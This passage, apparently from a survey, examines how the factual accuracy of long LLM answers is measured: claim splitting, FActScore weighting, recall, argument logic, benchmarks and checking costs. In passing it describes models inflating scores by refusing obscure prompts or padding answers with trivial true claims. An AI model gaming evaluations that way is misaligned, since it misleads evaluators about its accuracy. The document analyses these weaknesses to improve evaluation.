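For ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose but accuracy did not reliably rise with it. In one test on claims that joined four facts, the new method produced higher confidence than FActScore's splitter (0.644 compared with 0.616) but lower accuracy (0.652 compared with 0.844). Part of the accuracy gap may be misleading, because a claim that joins four facts is false if any one of them is false, so a verifier that rejects nearly everything can appear accurate. Still, higher confidence alone does not show that a split has improved the verdicts.

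Magomere and colleagues also trained their splitter to suit a verifier, which raised F1 by up to 6.24 points, according to *CREDENCE*. However, a splitter that works well with one verifier may need retraining for another.

Agreement between raters also depends on how the verdicts are combined. In *LONGQAEVAL*, the first release of their study of medical answers, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate answers that the physicians also rated. Sentence-by-sentence instructions raised its agreement with the physicians on correctness when each sentence kept its own rating. Agreement fell when a single incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. Under that rule, a disagreement over one sentence can change the rating of the whole answer, even if the raters agree on the rest.

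GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. But the physicians had rated nearly all the sentences correct, so this doesn't show how many medical errors GPT-4o would catch.

### Finding where the error is

Splitting a sentence into claims can be useful even if it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, because it shows which part of the sentence is wrong. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary stated that airlines consider weather and labour problems to be outside their control, and that experts disagree. The expert in the original interview accepted the point about weather but disagreed about labour. A verifier that judges the whole sentence can reject it without showing why. After splitting, only the claim that experts disagree about weather should fail, which tells an editor what to change.

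Min and colleagues tested whether verdicts on individual claims help ChatGPT correct errors. They gave it faulty sentences from biographies, along with relevant Wikipedia passages, and asked it to fix the errors. In some cases, they also gave it a list of the claims in each sentence, with the human verdict on each one.

The list helped ChatGPT find the words that human editors had changed. On biographies it had written, its score for locating errors rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100, and its score for supplying the right replacement words rose from 16.8 to 28.3. With the list, it returned a sentence unchanged or said it had no errors 3.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% without the list.

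These improvements came from human verdicts, and automatic verdicts may help less. In the earlier calculation for LLaMA with both tests, about 120 of the 413 rejected claims were supported by Wikipedia. An editor who trusted every rejection would find 293 unsupported claims, but would also change or delete 120 that were probably correct.

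## Turning verdicts into a score, and what the score leaves out

An editor can work from a list of rejected claims, but anyone comparing models usually wants a single number. FActScore's formula is a simple average. If A is the list of claims in an answer y, the answer's score is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I(a),

where |A| is the number of claims, and I(a) is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 if it does not. A reliable source supports eight of the nine claims in the Curie answer, so its score is 8/9, or 0.89. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it answers.

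Min and colleagues state that this formula rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is not open to reasonable dispute, every claim is equally important, and the facts in the source don't conflict or overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet the first and third assumptions, though Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. For example, it had a table listing one debut-director award for Sajid Nadiadwala's film *Kick*, but also a sentence stating that the film brought him several.

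The score also depends on what goes into the average. FActScore leaves out refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Annotators set aside claims unrelated to the person without checking them, but the published scores match the label counts only if these claims stay in the total as failures. The table shows how the scores change under other rules.

| System | Published score | Irrelevant claims left out | Refusals counted as zero |
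|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% | 64.9% |

Leaving out irrelevant claims raises PerplexityAI's score the most, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The share of its relevant claims that were supported is much higher than its published score. The order of the systems stays the same, but the gap between PerplexityAI and ChatGPT ranges from 13 to 21 points.

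Averaging by answer also gives a claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer. If the source supports all 10 claims in one biography and 20 of the 40 in another, the model's FActScore is 75%, although only 60% of its claims are supported.

### Equal weights hide serious errors

Suppose two answers about paracetamol each make nine claims and get one wrong, so both score 0.89. The first gives the wrong year for the drug's first sale. The second gives the maximum daily dose for an adult as 40 grams, ten times the usual limit.

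Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much the score falls when the most important part of an answer is wrong. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then make two altered versions of each answer, one with the key information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, the falsified answer said Sioux instead of Apache.

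GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important to the question, without considering whether it was correct. The table gives the results for questions with one right answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

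Falsifying the key information lowered FActScore by only six points. The original answers contained about 22 claims on average, so a single false claim should lower the score by between four and five points, however important it is. Looking only at vital claims made the change much easier to see.

The rule in the last row fails an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. It caught most of the falsified answers but also failed 45% of the originals. Some of the originals probably contained real errors, so some of those failures may have been correct. GPT-4o wrote, altered and checked the answers, and people might not have picked the same claims as vital.

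Importance is harder to judge when a question is open-ended. A biography, for example, has no single key fact. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital. With so many vital claims, the rule failed 74% of falsified answers and 53% of originals, a much smaller difference.

A weighted average would avoid a strict division between vital and other claims, but someone has to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but this assumes that every claim is more important than the one ranked below it. They leave open how to choose the weights, which may depend on the topic and on what users want.

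*MAD-Fact* (2025) compares several models' answers to the same question and gives a claim more weight the more answers it appears in. This resembles Nenkova and Passonneau's method for summaries. But how often models mention something is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If only one of five models warns about a rare but fatal drug interaction, that warning gets the lowest weight.

### Padding raises the score

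A model can also raise its score by adding true but uninformative claims. Suppose the Curie answer also said that Marie Curie was a person, that she lived in Europe and that she had a career. The source would now support 11 of 12 claims, and precision would rise from 0.89 to 0.92, although the year of death would still be wrong. With 91 such additions instead of three, the score would reach 0.99.

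*Core* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a biography of Joe Biden repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct from one another. Removing repeated claims is fairly simple, but whether a claim is informative depends on the reader. For example, most adults know that Curie was a physicist, but a child may not.

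Padding can be unintentional. Many answers open with background that nobody disputes, so a long introduction can keep the score high despite an error in the part the reader needs.

### A high average can leave many flawed answers

If each claim in a 35-claim biography has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is right is 0.98^35, or about 49%. A model with 98% precision would make at least one error in about half of its biographies. For 90% of them to have no errors, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

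Errors in real answers are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people may get most of one biography wrong, then make no mistakes in the next ten. The table shows three ways that 70 errors could be spread over 100 biographies with 35 claims each.

| How the 70 errors fall | Average precision | Biographies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| One error in each of 70 biographies | 98% | 70 |
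| Independently | 98% | about 51 |
| Two biographies entirely wrong | 98% | 2 |

The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, but they call for different responses. A reader might learn to avoid the two invented biographies, but if 70 of them contain an error, every biography needs checking.

An "any error fails" rule separates the three cases but, like any yes/no flag, gives a slip and a complete invention the same result. It also penalizes longer answers, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. With the same 98% accuracy, 83% of answers with 87 claims would contain an error.

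The verifier's false alarms add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, about half of perfect 35-claim biographies will fail the stricter rule, whereas averaging would lower their scores by only two points. A person should therefore check the rejected claims before anyone applies the stricter rule. A perfect biography would have fewer than one rejected claim on average, so this would be much less work than checking the whole text.

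Averaging is more useful for comparing models because it uses every verdict. The share of answers with a confirmed error better reflects what a reader will experience, especially if it counts only errors that matter.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

When Wanner and colleagues removed the key information from answers, FActScore barely changed, because it measures precision, which ignores omissions. Zhang compared four ways of prompting a model to judge an answer, to test how much it helps to list what the answer should contain.

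In all four, the judge received a question, a reference answer and the answer to be judged, and replied in a single call without searching. It labelled that last answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference was meant to count as partially supported.

The judge had four different prompts. The first was to list the answer's claims and check them against the reference. The second was to rate the whole answer using a rubric. The third was to list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covered them, and the fourth was to make both lists.

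The questions came from three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer covers several readings, QAMPARI has questions that call for a list, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a misconception. Zhang used 200 questions from each dataset, with two answers per question. The table gives the range of accuracy across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, the three judges that used every prompt.

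| What the judge did | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the answer's claims | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Rated the whole answer with a rubric | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Listed the reference's claims | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Listed both | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% | 96.8–98.0% |

On ASQA, listing the answer's claims was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic rubric, including for a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Listing the reference's claims was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than the rubric and used about 28% more tokens. Listing both sets of claims was less accurate on ASQA than listing the reference's claims alone, and used more tokens.

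Half of the answers in each dataset were exact copies of the reference, so a judge could score 50% on ASQA by calling everything supported. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite did little better than this when they listed each answer's claims, recognizing only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers, respectively.

The rubric mentioned completeness and the instructions for listing the answer's claims did not, but this difference doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. In a smaller test on 50 ASQA answers, Zhang told Opus to consider completeness while listing the claims, and its accuracy was still 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric.

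On TruthfulQA, where the faulty answers contained a misconception that contradicted the reference, listing the answer's claims did at least as well as the rubric. The advantage was at most about three points and was clear for only two of the four judges. This fits the idea that the method works when the error is in one of the answer's claims.

### What counts as a complete answer

Zhang constructed the labels instead of asking people to judge the answers. To make an incomplete ASQA answer, a program kept only the first half of the dataset's short answers, which cover different readings of the question. The result could be entirely true and still be labeled "partially supported". Listing the reference's claims is almost exactly the check needed to assign these labels, so the method's high accuracy shows that it detects omissions, not that it is better at judging facts.

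To see how much the labels mattered, Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand. The two sets of labels agreed on 51. The other nine were incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported because they were correct. One gave December 6, 1865 as the date the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified, while the reference also covered its passage by Congress.

These nine answers reversed the ranking of the methods. Under the constructed labels, listing the reference's claims came first and listing the answer's claims came last. Under Zhang's labels, listing the answer's claims got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the rubric got 52 or 53, and listing the reference's claims got 50 to 52. The lead over the rubric was one or two answers, and all the labels came from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. The check is too small to show which method people would prefer, but it shows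 that the ranking depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer should pass.

Checking against a strict reference can also penalize a good answer. When Zhang had two Claude models write their own answers to 50 ASQA questions, judges that listed the reference's claims called most of the full answers incomplete. Some probably were, but others may have covered the most natural reading of the question and left out ones few people would have in mind.

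The same problem affects any measure of factual recall. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built FactRBench, which measures precision and recall on 1,096 questions. For some questions they collected supported facts from four models' answers, and for others, taken from Reddit, they used facts from highly rated human answers.

One answer shows why it helps to measure both precision and recall. Asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B correctly said that the country had no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. The answer's precision was 100%, but its recall was 34%.

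Recall also depended heavily on who wrote the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B, which had not contributed to them, covered 64% of the facts drawn from models' answers but only 16% of those drawn from Reddit. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the greater variety of human answers, though the questions also differed. The 16% clearly should not be read as the share of necessary information that the model supplied, because several people answering the same question will mention many things that no single answer needs.

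Weighting the facts can help here, because missing a minor detail then lowers the score less. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all reference facts.

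Suppose the reference for a short life of Curie has five facts. Her first Nobel Prize, her second Nobel Prize, and her discovery of radium and polonium each have a weight of 1. Her work on mobile X-ray units in the First World War has a weight of 0.5, and her daughter's Nobel Prize has a weight of 0.25. The Curie answer covers the first three facts, so its ordinary recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its weighted recall is 3/3.75, or 80%.

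Across six models, Jafari and colleagues found that answers generally covered the important reference facts better than the full set of reference facts. Longer answers helped only up to a point. On questions from the LongFact dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact, with 44% recall and 29% precision. GPT-4o mini made about five, with 43% recall and 39% precision, so it covered nearly as much while making fewer unsupported claims.

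### Errors that no single claim contains

An answer can also be wrong in how it connects its facts. Take the sentence "After winning the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Marie Curie began teaching at the Sorbonne." A splitter might produce these two claims:

1. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
2. Marie Curie taught at the Sorbonne.

An answer might say that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and then began teaching at the University of Paris. Splitting this sentence can give two claims, that she won the prize and that she taught there. Both are true, so precision, the share of claims that are true, is 100%. But Curie began teaching there in 1906 and won the prize in 1911, so the sentence has the order wrong. The verifier can catch this error only if the list includes a third claim, that the prize came before the teaching. Precision then falls to 2/3.

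Liu and colleagues studied how often such connections disappear. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE, one of the splitters compared earlier, had extracted from two models' answers. On average, the list of claims for each answer left out 1.24 statements about time, cause or condition that mattered to the answer's meaning. Of the extracted claims, 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition.

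These losses made answers look more accurate than they were. In a larger set of answers, chosen because they had many such problems, annotators completed the faulty claims and the researchers checked them again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of these claims, with far fewer supported and more contradicted. This is probably because a vague claim is easy to support, and restoring its details gives the verifier something to contradict.

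VeriFact adds a repair step after splitting an answer into claims. Three models check for incomplete claims and missing connections, and a model then rewrites or adds claims. This cut missing connections from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. However, GPT-4o both helped find the problems and counted those that remained, which may make the repair look more effective than it was. A single model's labels also agreed only weakly with the annotators' labels (0.33, where 0 is chance agreement).

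Adding connections one at a time still misses some errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixes facts about an American football figure and a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100% even though the person it describes never existed. To catch this, the verifier has to check whether all the claims are about the same man.

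### When the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow

Reports usually argue for something, and a reader may care more about the conclusion than about any single fact. Suppose a report says that 12 towns introduced free school breakfasts, that absences in those towns fell by 10% the next year, and that free breakfasts therefore reduce absences. The source confirms the first two claims. The third may also pass if the verifier finds an unrelated study in which breakfasts did reduce absences, and precision would then be 3/3.

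But the report's evidence doesn't justify its conclusion. Absences might have fallen everywhere that year, for example because the previous winter had a severe flu outbreak. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the claim is that breakfasts reduce absences, and the grounds are the 10% fall in 12 towns. The warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that absences would not have fallen without the breakfasts. The report never states this or gives evidence for it. If absences also fell by 10% in similar towns without free breakfasts, the warrant fails, although both facts remain true.

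*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) uses Toulmin's model as part of a test for deep research reports. Annotators compare two reports on eight qualities. Three concern the report as a whole, such as whether it contradicts itself, and two concern whether a reader can follow each step. The last three concern whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the warrants are explicit and causal claims justified, and whether the report acknowledges uncertainty and counterarguments.

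The researchers found three recurring kinds of failure in reports that often lost these comparisons. Some reports made claims that were each plausible but could not all be true. Others moved smoothly between points without a logical link, or said that one thing caused another without explaining how.

Annotators needed detailed guidance to judge these qualities consistently. When they chose the more logical report without a rubric, agreement was 0.37, where 0 is chance. It rose to 0.67 with general definitions of the eight qualities and to 0.71 with questions written for each pair of reports. A model wrote those questions and pointed out passages to inspect, so some of the final increase may come from directing everyone to the same passages. Agreement was lowest, at 0.42, on whether a report contradicted itself, perhaps because conflicting statements can be many pages apart.

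Models that rate reports can miss broken arguments for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues damaged one quality at a time in 300 sampled cases and checked whether judges preferred the damaged report. OpenAI's o3 did so comparatively often when the damage affected warrants or the links between sentences. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason fill in the missing step. In the breakfast example, such a judge might assume that the 12 towns had been compared with others.

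*ReportLogic* covers only a report's argument, not whether its facts are correct. A well-argued report based on false figures could score well on it, just as the breakfast report could score well on FActScore.

### Combining claim checks with ratings of the whole report

Benchmarks for deep research reports in 2026 use both kinds of rating, but they combine them differently. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate. A model scores each report from 1 to 10 on coverage, insight, clarity, following instructions and up to three qualities specific to the task, and it sets the weights for each task. An agent then extracts factual statements, including those without citations, searches the web and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown.

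They tested nine systems on 100 tasks, using reports collected between August and November 2025. The table shows four of them.

| System | Quality (out of 10) | Statements right | Statements per report | Wrong statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 76.6% | 87.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 60.7% | 57.3 | 6.2 |
| Manus | 5.95 | 82.3% | 57.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 76.4% | 25.1 | 1.8 |

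Manus had the highest share of correct statements but the second-lowest quality score, while Claude had the second-lowest share of correct statements but the second-highest quality score. Across all nine systems, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.08, so the quality score gave no useful indication of factual accuracy. This is partly deliberate, because the instructions for the task-specific qualities exclude factual accuracy, but the low correlation is still a good reason to publish both scores.

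Gemini and DeepSeek had almost the same share of right statements, but Gemini's reports contained more than twice as many wrong ones because they were much longer. Unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones for every system, so missing evidence lowered the scores more than contradiction did. The verdicts were also uncertain. The agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements when wrong and unknown counted as one label.

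Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, combine everything into one average. It has six parts:

- the share of required points that the report covers from the user's files
- the share that it covers from a fixed collection of web pages
- the share of required documents that it cites
- the share of its claims that the cited source supports
- the share of a checklist of instructions that it follows
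- a holistic rating of its depth and logic

Each part counts for one-sixth of the total, so even a large difference in accuracy can make little difference to the total. With the smallest of the three web collections reported in full, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions about equally well (83.0% and 84.9%), but sources supported only 56.4% of GPT-4.1's claims, compared with 81.3% of Gemini's. That 25-point difference changes the total by about four points. Factual accuracy still affects the ranking more than the depth rating does, because it varied far more between models (from 42% to 87%, compared with 58 to 71 for depth).

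*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds fact-checking into the rating. A model judges each report against criteria that people have reviewed, then compares pairs of reports on their reasoning and usefulness. It requests a check only when a claim could affect its judgment, and it uses the result in that judgment instead of producing a separate score. This avoids checking dozens of minor claims, but the model has to recognize which claims matter, and it may not check a false one that sounds plausible.

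The combined method matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. A model that simply read both reports and chose one matched 67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the results of the fact checks left the combined method's figure at 69. Preferences are a poor test of fact-checking, so the checks may still have been useful. The method agreed with people least often about evidence, on 47 of the 80 pairs.

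Reports edited in known ways are a better test. Wu and colleagues edited 40 reports to produce versions that were better, worse or no different overall, and people confirmed the direction of each change. The method correctly identified 32 of the 40 better versions but only 19 of the 40 worse ones, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold for calling a tie on the same reports.

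## What claim-by-claim checking costs

Checking only the claims that matter, as CompareDR does, saves money, but the amount saved depends on the price of each check. In published studies, that price ranges from under two cents to about $13 per claim, depending mostly on who does the checking and how much they have to read.

### What people cost

Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers and £0.60 to flag the errors in a pair. Bologna and colleagues paid physicians $25 an hour and timed them. Min and colleagues spent about $4 on each biography. The table converts these figures into the cost of one person rating one answer.

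| Rater | Task | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | Score overall quality | £0.15 |
| Crowdworker | Flag several kinds of error | £0.30 |
| Physician | Rate a whole medical answer (239 seconds) | $1.66 |
| Physician | Rate up to six of its sentences (460 seconds) | $3.19 |
| Freelance fact-checker | Check every claim in a biography | about $4 |

The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, so at $4 per biography, each claim cost 10 to 15 cents to check. At the freelancers' rate of $15 to $25 an hour, $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or about half a minute or less per claim. The price was this low because a model had already split the text into claims, only one person checked most of the biographies, and each worker received three biographies of the same person together, which saved time. Even so, the researchers estimated that checking 6,500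 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000.

Whole-answer rating costs less per rater, but researchers often pay several people to rate each answer. Hosking and colleagues collected four ratings per answer, so flagging errors cost £1.20 per answer, or about $1.50 at the time. Checking a biography claim by claim therefore cost less than three times as much. The comparison is rough because the texts differed and the flaggers also looked for other kinds of error.

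The price per faulty answer found matters more than the price per answer. The crowdworkers probably caught no more than about 21% of the faulty answers, so a method that caught all of them could cost 4.7 times as much per answer without costing more per faulty answer found. At $4 per answer, compared with $1.50 for the crowdworkers, claim-by-claim checking would break even if it caught about 57% of the faulty answers.

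Expert work is far more expensive. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used more than 400 expert-hours to build a set of 944 labelled claims from deep research reports. Each claim took about 25 minutes, or $13 at the outside experts' average pay of $30 an hour. At this rate, a report with 100 claims would take 42 hours and cost about $1,270, compared with about $12 at the rate for biographies.

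The 25 minutes include the time experts spent reviewing a claim again when an AI checker disagreed with its current label. On the main part of the set, the first round took 65.5% of the experts' time. In the last two rounds, each claim that still needed review took about 30% as long as a claim had in the first round, so reviewing someone else's evidence is evidently much quicker than finding it.

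Hiring cheaper workers may not save any money. Krishna and colleagues tested workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on planted errors and found that they judged only 62% of the items correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with writing experience scored about 90%.

Software that highlights relevant passages didn't save time overall either. Annotators checking clauses against long stories took 85 seconds per clause for the first five with the highlights and 116 without them, but over all clauses they averaged 48 seconds with the highlights and 41 without. Most annotators said they had to read the whole document anyway, and after that the highlights were little help.

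### What models cost

Companies charge for models by the token, with separate rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The table shows what Huang and colleagues paid for several checkers that search for documents and read them. All the checkers used GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices, and each "claim" was a full sentence from a report.

| Checker | Cost per claim | Cost for 100 claims | Accuracy |
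|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact, one claim at a time | $1.16 | $116 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact, five claims together | $0.30 | $30 | 77.9% |
| DeepFact, ten claims together | $0.21 | $21 | 76.3% |
| SmolAgents | $0.62 | $62 | 68.8% |
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | $18 | 69.1% |
| GPT-Researcher, deeper search | $0.28 | $28 | 68.3% |

A model that just reads a 10,000-word report and scores it needs about 13,000 input tokens, which cost about three cents at the same prices. DeepFact used about 517,000 input tokens per claim.

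Spending more doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. SmolAgents cost three times as much as DeepFact did when checking ten claims at a time, and was less accurate. Deeper searching did not improve GPT-Researcher's accuracy. Using DeepFact to check claims one at a time, instead of in groups of ten, adds $95 to the cost of checking a 100-claim report and prevents about seven wrong verdicts, or roughly $13 per error prevented.

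Those seven matter more than the small change in accuracy suggests, because grouping mainly makes the checker pass more unsupported claims. Going by the published precision and recall, DeepFact passed about one in five unsupported claims when checking one at a time, and about two in five when checking ten together. It wrongly rejected about the same share of supported claims either way. The cheaper, grouped setting therefore suits a first look at a report better than a final check.

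Smaller models cost less per token. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. *FineVerify* (2026) lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2. With DeepFact's token counts, checking a 100-claim report would cost about $47 with GPT-5.4 mini and $17 with GPT-5-mini, compared with $116 with GPT-4.1. The smaller models might use more tokens, though, and might be less accurate.

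Search fees are extra, and *FineVerify* puts them at $10 per 1,000 searches. DeepFact can run up to ten searches per claim, so fees could add as much as $10 to the cost of checking the report.

Checking costs far less when the verifier reads less. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a system for checking claims that come with images, GPT-5.1 read about 11,000 tokens per claim. The model cost $0.013 per claim at the rate for jobs that can wait, and the image search cost $0.003. Checking a hundred claims would cost $1.60. Such a system can't read dozens of research papers for each claim, so this price is a better guide to the cost of checking news and simple facts than a scientific report.

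Judging the claims may also be only part of the cost. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* compares grading mathematical proofs whole with checking them block by block. For 1,600 runs, whole grading cost $30 and block-by-block checking cost $264. Checking the blocks accounted for only about a third of the $264. The rest went on rewriting the proofs as blocks, checking that the rewriting was faithful, and settling the final grade. Proofs need no web search, but a long answer, like a proof, has to be split up, and someone has to check the split.

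### Sharing searches between claims

Claims in the same answer often concern the same person or event, so a checker that handles each claim alone will search for the same pages repeatedly. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted the searches that six checkers made. SAFE can run five searches and eight language model calls for a single claim. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide on a claim, while VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and then extracts and judges the claims together.

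EAVer, the researchers' own checker, groups claims by subject and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found, and uses the note to judge every claim in the group.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Search fees at $10 per 1,000 | Unsupported claims marked as supported |
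|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | $1.07 | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | $0.38 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | $0.36 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | $0.19 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | $0.16 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | $0.03 | 36% |

The last column comes from a set of human-labelled answers. SAFE made the most searches and missed the most errors, so many of its searches were probably redundant. When the researchers made EAVer search for every group regardless of confidence, searches per answer on that set rose from 4.1 to 7.7, but the share of errors it missed hardly changed.

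EAVer is a small open model with special training, so a general model given the same instructions may need more searches. EAVer also accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. It uses few enough searches to be practical for checking thousands of answers, but a reader who needs one answer to be right would want a more careful check.

Checking several statements in one request also saves money, because they share one set of instructions. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), models checked mathematical statements written in a formal language. Putting about 15 statements in each request cut the cost per statement from 3.6 to 1.3 cents with GPT-5.5, and from 2.3 to 0.6 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. These statements needed no searching, so the saving comes from making fewer requests.

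### Checking only some of the claims

Another way to save money is to check a random sample of the claims. Krishna and colleagues tested this on their long summaries by scoring them with a random half of the clause ratings and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from all the ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.89, so the half and full ratings put roughly 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries in the same order.

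Part of this agreement is automatic, because the full set contains the half sample. Even if every summary had the same underlying error rate and the scores differed only by chance, tau would be about 0.5. The observed figures are well above that, so half the clauses provide most of the information about which summaries are better.

The drawback was that raters' scores for the same summary varied 30% to 40% more. On the biomedical summaries, scores varied more among raters who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer than among raters who scored the whole summary. Results were better when each rater had a different random sample, probably because three raters then cover more of the text. If each judges half the clauses, together they cover about 88% of them.

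Bologna and colleagues found that physicians' ratings of three sentences per answer had a correlation above 0.8 with their ratings of up to six. This evidence is weaker because the three sentences are among the six, and that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7. Physicians differed less from each other on correctness when rating three sentences than when rating whole answers, though the scarcity of incorrect sentences may explain part of the difference.

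Both teams drew their samples from ratings they had already collected, so neither timed a rater who had only half the work. The medical researchers expect rating three sentences to take about as long as rating a whole answer. It may take longer, because a physician has to read the question and answer however many sentences they rate. Likewise, halving the clauses to rate in a long summary saves less than half the time, because the first few take the longest.

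### Why a sample can't clear an answer

Suppose an answer has 30 claims, three of them false, so its precision is 90%. A checker who picks *n* of the *N* claims at random will get an estimate of the precision *p* with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ).

Checking ten randomly chosen claims from a 30-claim answer with a precision of 90% gives a standard error of √(0.09/10 × 20/29), or about 0.08. The estimate will typically be off by about eight percentage points, which is too much to tell whether this answer is better than one with a precision of 85%.

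Averaging over many answers reduces the error. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 checks to measure a model's precision, and the true precision of its answers has a standard deviation of 15 points. Checking all 30 claims in each of 33 answers gives an average with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Checking ten claims in each of 100 answers lowers that to about 1.7 points, because the larger set of answers is more representative. Checking a sample of each answer's claims is therefore a good way to compare systems, as long as splitting and reading the extra answers doesn't take too much work.

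Someone who wants to know whether a single answer is safe to use has a different problem. The chance that ten random claims include none of the three false ones is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 28%.

If only one claim is false, the chance of missing it is 20/30, or 67%, so the sample will probably contain no errors even though the answer does.

| False claims among 30 | Chance that a sample of 10 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
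|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 19 claims |
| 1 | 67% | 29 claims |

Correcting the answer requires finding every error, and a sample of ten has only a 3% chance of containing all three false claims. These figures assume a perfect verifier. If the verifier misses one false claim in five, the chance that ten checks catch the error when an answer has only one falls from 33% to 27%.

Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that partial rating may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but they considered this a minor concern because systems at the time made so many. The concern becomes more serious as models improve. When an answer has fewer errors, raters have to check a larger share of its claims before they can treat the absence of detected errors as good evidence of accuracy.

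### Checking the riskiest claims first

A checker with a limited budget can do better than a random sample by starting with the claims that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. In the paracetamol example, the maximum dose is more important to check than the year the drug first went on sale, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

Reports can contain hundreds of claims, so Huang and colleagues used both considerations to choose which ones their experts would check. They rated each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the report's main conclusion depends on it) and set a quota for each level. Under their example quotas, a sample of 40 claims would include 16 from level 5, 14 from level 4, 8 from level 3, 2 from level 2 and none from level 1.

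Within each level, they made a claim more likely to be chosen if an automatic checker had doubted it. For instance, if two of ten claims have three times the weight of the others, each of those two has a 3/14, or 21%, chance of being picked first, and each of the others has a 7% chance. Claims that the automatic checker had wrongly accepted could still be chosen.

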